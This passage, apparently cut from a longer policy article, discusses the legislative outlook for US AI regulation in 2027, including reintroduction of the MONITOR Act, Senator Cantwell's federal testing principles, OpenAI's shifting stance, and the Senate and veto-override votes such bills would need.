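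Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027. Bills from the current Congress will expire, so Schiff will have to reintroduce the MONITOR Act about a month after first introducing it. The change in control should help with one obstacle, since Johnson will no longer decide which bills reach the House floor. Cantwell may also return as chair of the Commerce Committee. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) reported that she published six principles in October, including NIST standards and continuous testing by the government and outside groups. Her staff had not settled how to enforce them, and the principles do not mention a license.

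OpenAI's public position is also still changing. In early December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called for standards to ensure that people "remain in control of the future". Their call is consistent with either licensing or the company's June plan, under which officials could not stop a release.

Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats will need Republican support. A bill will also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto, which takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if every member votes. Trump told foreign leaders on November 19 that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.
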